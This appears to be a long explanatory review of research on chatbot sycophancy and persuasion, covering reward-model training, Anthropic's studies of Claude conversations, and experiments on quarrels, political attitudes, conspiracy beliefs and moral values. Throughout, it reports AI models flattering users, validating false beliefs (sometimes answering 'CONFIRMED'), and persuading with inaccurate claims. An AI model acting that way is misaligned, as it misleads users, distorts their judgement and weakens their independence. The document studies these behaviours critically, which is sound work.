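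Replies from Reddit users and advice columnists endorsed the action 39% of the time. The researchers describe the models' rate as 48% higher, but they plot this as a difference from the human rate, which suggests they mean 48 percentage points. The models' rate would then be about 87%, rather than the 58% that a relative increase would give.

The measure includes only replies that give an explicit verdict, which for the typical model were 885 of 3,027. If a user asks how to tell their sister they won't be coming, for example, a chatbot that drafts the message has accepted the decision without endorsing it. When the researchers also counted such replies, models still endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

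The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases where the forum's top-voted verdict was against them. The Decoder describes one such post, from someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

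The human rate in this test is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. A chatbot that was lenient towards everybody or made random mistakes would also score above 0%. A stricter test of flattery would be to describe the same quarrel from each side and check whether the chatbot agrees with both people.

Enthusiasm is a poor guide to sycophancy, since a calm reply without compliments can still be sycophantic. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (being too eager to please) and excitement. Highly sycophantic chatbots scored 2.17 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones on uncritical agreement, but only 0.46 above them on excitement.

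### Why training on approval produces sycophancy

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 partly on users' clicks, but training can produce sycophancy even when companies pay people to compare replies carefully. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which such raters often preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones. Companies train a program called a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that the program scores highly.

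This process can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good replies and pick the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the chatbot's odds of agreeing become:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

The setting β (beta) controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. If it agreed half the time before training, it will agree 69% of the time after training with a β of 0.5, and 98% with a β of 0.1. Real training may stop well short of these theoretical end points, but it still makes the chatbot agree more often.

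*Via Negativa* argues that collecting more comparisons can't solve the problem, because a rater's choice doesn't show whether the reply was better or merely more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a constraint that stops training from increasing agreement with the user and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. Companies could also ask raters a different question. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users tended to choose a model's original replies when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose a retrained model's replies more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

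### Sycophancy in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how often a chatbot flatters people in ordinary use. The company randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, then limited the sample to unique users, which left about 639,000. Software identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as requests for personal guidance, meaning that people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job. About a quarter of these conversations concerned health, about a quarter careers, and 12% relationships.

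An automatic classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude would count as sycophantic if it told someone that their partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only their side, or if it helped someone find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

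The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationship conversations were more common, so they produced more sycophantic cases than spirituality did, roughly 1,100 or about a third of the total.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the person pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic suggests pushback as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, where people pushed back 21% of the time, compared with 15% on average elsewhere. But six more cases of pushback per 100 conversations, each adding nine percentage points to the risk of sycophancy, would raise the rate by only about half a point. People's one-sided accounts of their relationships seem a more likely explanation, since Claude usually can't hear from the partner.

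Some partners are manipulative, but the classifier, like Claude, had only the user's account. It could therefore judge whether Claude was too confident, but not whether Claude was wrong. A classifier built on Claude may also apply Claude's standard for a reasonable reply. Anthropic checked only a small number of the classifier's judgements by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

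Anthropic used the patterns it had found to write artificial conversations about relationships, and trained its next models on them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Unlike in training on user approval, the grader has no personal stake in the quarrel.

Anthropic tested new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This makes the test harder because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other topics. One user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't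 clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The rate halved in conversations that had already gone wrong, so the improvement in ordinary use could be larger or smaller. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many things change between models.

### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether sycophancy changes what people think or do, which none of these measurements show. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel taken from Reddit and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference between the groups in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

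| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Judging by the reported confidence intervals, the live chat changed participants' belief that they were right by roughly 0.6 SD and their willingness to make amends by roughly 0.25 SD. These effects may be smaller than those in the imagined quarrels because people know much more about their own disputes than a chatbot can tell them. Participants trusted the flattering chatbot 8% to 9% more than the critical one and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

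The comparison chatbot makes these effects hard to interpret. According to the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups could therefore come from flattery, from the effects of being scolded, such as guilt, or from both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a neutral chatbot, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

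*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the scolding mattered. An extra experiment with 1,099 people compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation, people who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Cheng's team asked different questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that a flattering chatbot affects people's view of a quarrel less than the table implies.

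### Political attitudes and overconfidence

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 Americans took part in three experiments. They had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. One group talked to a chatbot that validated their opinions, another talked to one that questioned them, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). This comparison makes it possible to separate the effects of flattery from those of disagreement.

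Iyer reports that the flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Comparing only the two chatbots would have shown a gap of about five points, but flattery accounts for only slightly more than half of it.

People who used the flattering chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered it unbiased and the disagreeable chatbot highly biased.

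In the third experiment, some flattering chatbots gave facts that supported the user's opinion, while others only validated it. The one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A company could therefore remove the validation from a chatbot and leave most of its influence on political attitudes intact.

Ordinary GPT-4o, with no instructions to flatter users, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. This condition is closer to everyday use, since very few people use a chatbot that researchers have told to agree with them.

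### Ordinary chatbots and everyday decisions

Evidence on ordinary chatbots is mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment in which 105 people used a standard GPT model while trying to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Their confidence in their guesses rose by 5.4 points (0.24 standard deviations) because the model tended to offer examples that fitted those guesses.

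The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a much larger experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then some decided without help, some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and some consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic.

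The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations (SD) closer together than people who had decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, users' accuracy improved by 0.12 SD. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

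Even a biased adviser can be useful if it mentions something the person hadn't considered. Suppose a woman is leaning towards putting all her savings into shares, and a chatbot gives her five arguments for it and three against. If she had thought of only one of the objections herself, she now knows two more. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that regular users expect some flattery and discount it. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, which fits this explanation.

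The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not leave them further apart than people who decided alone. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, they found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. These findings are evidence against the fear that competition for users will make chatbots ever more flattering, though users may still prefer the present amount of flattery to none.

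In the experiment's investment puzzles, everyone faced the same written problem, and the chatbot could raise objections from general knowledge. When someone asks about a quarrel, the chatbot has little except the user's account, which may leave out the most relevant objection. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and non-moral decisions, but dividing money with a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a brother, so their result should reassure people who ask a chatbot about savings more than those who ask about a marriage.

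### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies of people's relationships, with a total of 3,075 participants. They first asked 228 people what support they would want when seeking advice. People valued emotional support (0.77 SD) and reassurance about their own worth (0.64 SD) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. They valued practical information about equally from both.

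In the next study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the flattering one rated it higher for emotional support (by 0.54 SD) and reassurance (by 0.73 SD), but found it no more informative. The flattering chatbot therefore gave people more of what they mainly want from friends. In a third study, with 592 people, those who had used the flattering chatbot expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

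In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters, choosing from topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of users of the neutral chatbot (0.19 SD). They were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD). Both effects are small, and neither was stronger among people with weaker social ties.

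Statistical analysis suggested that satisfaction was lower because the flattering chatbot seemed almost as understanding as the people in participants' lives. Participants rated those people 0.56 points higher for understanding than the neutral chatbot, but only 0.13 points higher than the flattering one.

However, software rewrote the neutral chatbot's replies to remove any validating language, so it may have seemed colder than an ordinary chatbot. Three weeks with a cold chatbot could have made friends seem warmer by comparison. In that case, some of the difference in satisfaction would exist because its users became more satisfied, not because users of the flattering chatbot became less so. Comparing both groups with the group that had no chatbot can't settle this, because that group answered only the first and last surveys, while the others also reported on their social lives during the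 trial.

Participants who used the flattering chatbot did not spend less time with other people than those who used the neutral one. But as in the trials by Fang and by Kirk, this comparison would not show a drop in time with other people if it happened in both groups.

In the last study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which. The flattering one was the first choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who preferred it mostly did so because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

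### Friends who flatter, and people who need comfort

Friends often take our side too, which raises the question of whether chatbots are any worse. Cheng's team tested part of this by giving people identical replies and telling some of them that a person had written theirs. People trusted the supposed human more, but flattery had about the same effect on their judgement either way, so flattery from a machine doesn't seem especially persuasive.

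If so, the difference lies in how much flattery people receive and what else comes with it. The models in Cheng's study endorsed users' actions far more often than human advisers did, but those advisers were columnists and strangers on Reddit. The study did not measure close friends, who may be much more indulgent. However, friends may also know the other person in a quarrel, remember a similar one, and have to live with the consequences of bad advice. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, including from friends and family, so at least some users hear a second opinion.

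Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that a warning helps people discount a chatbot's flattery the way they can discount a friend's if they know the friend always takes their side. In their study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in its integrity by 0.18 SD, but had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

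Another defence of validation is that it can steady a person in distress. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, accepts that flattering replies can provide emotional support in the short term but warns of later dependence. The three-week study supports the claim about short-term support. People felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, but their emotional well-being over the study was no different. The study did not test people in crisis, for whom brief relief might matter a great deal.

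A chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing with them. For example, it can tell a man that it makes sense to feel hurt by his wife's remark without telling him that he was right to read her messages. In Cheng's first experiment, taking people's side changed how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, but a friendly tone did not. In practice, though, kindness and agreement may be hard to separate, as they were in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

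### Whether the effects last

Cheng's and Rathje's teams questioned people soon after a conversation, so the effects they found may have passed by the next day. In the three-week study, some effects persisted as long as people kept using the chatbot. Participants were more inclined to ask it for advice early in the study and remained so throughout. They also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. But the last survey came at the end of the three weeks, so it is unclear whether satisfaction with friends recovers once the conversations stop.

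*LLMs as Oracles* examined whether people rely more on a flattering chatbot over time. Over three weeks, its users increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and their relationships. A direct comparison found practically no difference between this trend and the one for a balanced chatbot (p = 0.99), although the overall rise in such personal questions was statistically significant only for the flattering one. People may simply bring more personal questions to any chatbot as they get used to it.

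The experiments on quarrels also measured what people intended to do rather than what they later did. Someone who feels entirely in the right may still apologise a few days later, after sleeping on it or talking to a friend. Researchers could check by contacting participants a month later and, with their permission, asking the other person in the quarrel whether the participant had apologised.

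## Experiments on beliefs and values

A sycophantic chatbot reinforces what people already think. Chatbots might also change people's beliefs, either when instructed to persuade them or while answering their questions without any such instruction. The evidence on instructed persuasion is much stronger, but most people use chatbots that nobody has told to persuade them.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories

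Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence for three rounds, while a comparison group talked to it about an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who had been 80% sure would typically end up 64% sure. The effect had not faded two months later.

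Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, with only about a quarter falling below the midpoint of the scale. But psychologists had often assumed that facts do little to change such beliefs. Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because they offered general rebuttals, whereas the chatbot could answer each person's own reasons.

### Persuasion about politics

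*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points.

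The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made a chatbot persuasive. The table shows how much each change increased persuasion, with baselines that Hackenburg and colleagues added in the journal version.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 | 6.1 to 6.9 |
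| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Software picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Facts mattered more than psychological technique. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to appeal to the user's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as a sympathetic canvasser would, were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

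However, the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. A large number of relevant-sounding claims may persuade people whether or not they are true, since few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes.

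The small effect of personal information is surprising, given how often people worry about tailored propaganda. Other results are mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a debate experiment, found that the model was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the people it was trying to persuade. Researchers typically gave the models a few facts about each person, such as age and political party, and only one conversation, so the results may not apply to a chatbot with a long memory of the user.

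### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested opinions that are probably harder to change. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, mostly among people who had opposed that candidate. Opinions on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted by more than ten points, perhaps because fewer people had firm views about it.

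Some people also changed how they said they would vote. Among participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. The effects were larger in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. This supports the British finding that much of the persuasion comes from the information chatbots give. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

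These effects may be larger than a campaign could achieve. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a voter can leave a chat as soon as it turns to an election. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so some may have reported a change because they thought the researchers wanted one. People may also resist a chatbot they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot that argued for the consensus view among economists was less convincing to people who perceived it as politically biased.

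Participants' wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain all of the change, because some of it lasted. About a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after a nine-minute conversation.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

A small experiment in Hong Kong seems to show effects growing over time instead of fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate eight kinds of misconduct from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one case, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. Participants discussed four of the cases for five minutes each with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. It argued for leniency if they had rated the case above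 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After rating the other four cases, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and reached 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral chats. The reported effects ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations at the end of the session and grew to between 1.0 and more than 2 by the follow-up.

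However, the further movement over the two weeks was small and not statistically significant in either direction. Some of it may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they would tend to move anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this using cases that participants had not discussed. Ratings of these cases hardly changed during the session, so regression does not explain the immediate effect. But those that started above 5 had fallen significantly by the follow-up. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the change lasted two weeks than that it grew.

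The comparison with neutral chats also doesn't show how much the chatbot's arguments mattered. Thinking for five minutes about why a manager might promote a relative could soften a harsh judgement even without those arguments. A better comparison would have been a chatbot that discussed the same case without taking a side.

The study's title refers to "moral values", but participants rated a few cases that the researchers chose because people find them only moderately wrong. Their views on punishment changed much less consistently than their moral judgements. After the chatbot argued for leniency, they judged the behaviour less immoral but did not want significantly less punishment for it. If their values had changed, both answers would probably have changed.

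Participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it about as convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice such an attempt and still like the persuader.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Biased writing assistants fall between open persuasion and ordinary use, because someone has given the software a slant but the user has only asked for help with a text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with suggestions from a model that favoured one side. Participants' texts and the opinions they reported afterwards both leaned towards that side.

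*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes later experiments of this kind. Most participants did not realise that the assistant had influenced them, and warning them about its bias did not reduce the effect. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing changed attitudes more than the same suggestions in a fixed text.

The act of writing may explain part of this difference. People partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, and after adapting a message to an audience, they tend to remember the subject the way they described it. A person who accepts a suggested sentence about the benefits of social media has, in a sense, made the argument themselves. In personal use, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a message to an estranged father may likewise come to see the quarrel the way the draft describes it, though these experiments concerned public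 issues rather than family ones.

### Neutral questions about history

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested an ordinary model without a persuasive purpose. They had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read Wikipedia summaries, while others read summaries that GPT-4o had written, either in response to a neutral request or with a deliberately liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

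| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, neutral request | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Summaries produced by the neutral request shifted readers' opinions to the left by a tenth of a point on average, about half the effect of the deliberately liberal summaries. An accurate summary can shift opinions by giving more space to either the strikers' demands or the disruption they caused.

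The result is less secure than it first appears, because the neutral summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analysed each group separately. Smaller groups make effects harder to detect, but a further analysis found moderate support for no effect. The comparison also can't show which text was slanted, because readers of GPT-4o's summaries would have ended up further left than Wikipedia's readers if GPT-4o leaned left, if Wikipedia leaned right, or both.

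The choice of events probably contributed to the effect too. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had thought the team might well find nothing. He believes it found an effect because few people know much about these events, and that it would probably have found none if it had used the attacks of 11 September 2001. If so, chatbots have most influence on subjects where people have not yet formed an opinion, and people may be most likely to ask about those subjects.

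### A temporary shift towards personal concerns

Rahman and colleagues tested whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot can affect values as well as opinions. They asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. Each dilemma set someone's own interests against obligations to other people. Before advising on one of three dilemmas, participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. A comparison group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

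After writing their advice, participants read short descriptions of people with different priorities and rated how similar each person was to themselves, from 1 to 6. The researchers calculated:

personal focus = average rating of personal values − average rating of social values

Personal values include achievement, power, pleasure and independence. Social values include tradition, security and concern for others. A score of 0 means someone gives both kinds equal weight.

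Talking to a model raised personal focus by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 SD), compared with reading the fixed text. Participants rated achievement and power as more important, but their concern for others hardly fell. The difference had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which they considered without AI. But with only 50 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a lasting effect of 0.2 points.

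Models from three companies had similar effects, which suggests that the cause is something the models share. Rahman and colleagues point to research in which chatbots expressed the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, who put more weight on personal achievement. But the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, and thinking longer about a stranger's career may make people more aware of their own ambitions. The researchers could have tested whether the effect depended on AI by having another group discuss the dilemma with a person.

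Even an effect that lasts only a few minutes could matter, because someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer may reply to the employer while ambition still seems unusually important. Participants rated all three chatbots favourably, and their ratings did not predict whose values shifted, so a user's impression of a chatbot may be a poor guide to its influence.

### Unchanged and more moderate views

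In some experiments, AI changed how people treated their opponents but not what they believed. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways for one person in a divisive online conversation to phrase their messages. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed.

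Experiments by Rathje's team and by Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a chatbot without special instructions does not necessarily make people's views more extreme, and may even bring their decisions closer together. The conspiracy experiment shows that a chatbot can moderate beliefs that people care about, but the researchers had told it to argue. A user who brings up a conspiracy theory without asking for criticism may get a weaker challenge.

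### From one answer to a worldview

Most of these experiments measured opinions only on the subject of the conversation, which is much narrower than a worldview. A person who becomes ten points more favourable to a railway policy has not necessarily changed their view of government. The best evidence of a wider effect comes from Costello and colleagues, whose participants also became somewhat less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of one warm chatbot also became more likely to believe that AI assistants in general are conscious. However, the Hong Kong participants did not consistently extend their new judgements to punishment, and the shift in values did not last until the next dilemma.

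It is also hard to infer the effect of years of use from one conversation. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points and 40% of that remains a month later, which is close to the British results. If the person has the same conversation every month, and the accumulated change keeps shrinking to 40% of its size each month, the change just after each conversation is:

new change = 0.4 × previous change + 10

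This gives 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it never exceeds 16.7. But the one-month result would be the same if 40% of each change were permanent and the rest vanished within days. Each conversation would then add 4 lasting points, and the total would reach 54 just after the twelfth. That is probably too high, because hearing the same arguments for the twelfth time should have less effect than hearing them for the first. A single follow-up can't distinguish the two patterns, so researchers would need to ask the same people again after three months and after a year. The conspiracy experiment found no fading over two months, so the pattern may depend on the kind of belief.

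The combined effect of many conversations depends as much on the direction of each change in belief as on how long it lasts. If 100 conversations each caused a permanent change of one point in the same direction, the total would be 100 points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be only about 10 points (the square root of 100) in one direction or the other. A person who asks about taxes one day and a poet the next may be influenced in unrelated ways.

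A consistent lean would not cancel out in this way. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way, including race riots and protests against unions. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models from three companies moved people's values in the same direction, so switching between chatbots might not help. A lean too slight to notice in any one answer could therefore matter more over time than a single forceful argument. But companies change their models every few months, and a later version may lean differently.

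*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI system become more biased themselves, across several kinds of task. But learning a bias in an experimental task is very different from changing one's politics or values, which friends, family and the news also influence. Those influences may be one reason most of the persuasion in the political experiments had faded after a month, and they would be weaker for an isolated person.

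Researchers testing whether chatbots change people's worldviews would need to give participants chatbots with different slants for many months, then ask them about subjects they had never discussed with the chatbot. They could also ask participants' friends whether they had noticed a change, since people may not notice gradual changes in themselves. Telling participants that their chatbot might be slanted, and getting their consent, would make the trial easier to justify but might make them more sceptical than ordinary users. Comparing people who happened to receive different versions of a commercial model would avoid this problem, if the company had assigned the versions at random and kept them in use long enough.

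## Heavy users' beliefs outside the laboratory

Heavy users choose their own subjects and may talk with chatbots for years, whereas in most experiments on belief, researchers choose the subject and the conversation lasts a few minutes. Most evidence about heavy users comes from chat records, which contain what they typed but only hints of what they came to believe.

### Rating conversations for disempowerment potential

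Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time. They studied three kinds of harm, which they call disempowerment: people may come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, a chatbot might convince them that the forest is worthless scrub, press them into putting jobs before wildlife when they care more about wildlife, or draft a letter that they send although it doesn't express their view.

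A chat record rarely shows what someone believed or valued beforehand, so the researchers rated disempowerment potential, the risk of such a distortion judged from the text alone. A small model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives approximate rates among all 1.5 million conversations.

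| Distortion of | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

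These rates measure how often conversations are risky, not how often users' beliefs change. The ratings for value judgements and actions depend mainly on how much the user leaves Claude to decide, so someone who keeps asking Claude whether they are a good person would score highly even if the answers matched what they already thought. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor. Patients depend on a doctor's advice, but it disempowers them only if the doctor acts against what they consider their own interests. The rate for reality distortion also doesn't measure how common delusions are, because a made-up fact can get the same rating as a conspiracy theory that Claude confirms.

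The researchers checked the software against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases, so the check provides little evidence of how often the software wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. Even rare mistakes of that kind could inflate a rate of 1 in 1,300. The rate could also be too low, because the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a test sample.

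A heavy user's risk also depends on how the risky conversations are spread among users. If they occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have slightly more than a 50% chance of at least one with severe potential for reality distortion. If a few people account for most of them, the typical heavy user would have none. The researchers could not tell which pattern is closer to the truth, because they examined each conversation separately and did not follow users over time.

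### What the risky conversations contained

Claude validated false beliefs that users had suggested, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", far more often than it invented them, which it seldom did. The beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt, such as whether a love interest had hidden feelings. In most of these conversations, the potential for distortion grew as the user built on each reply.

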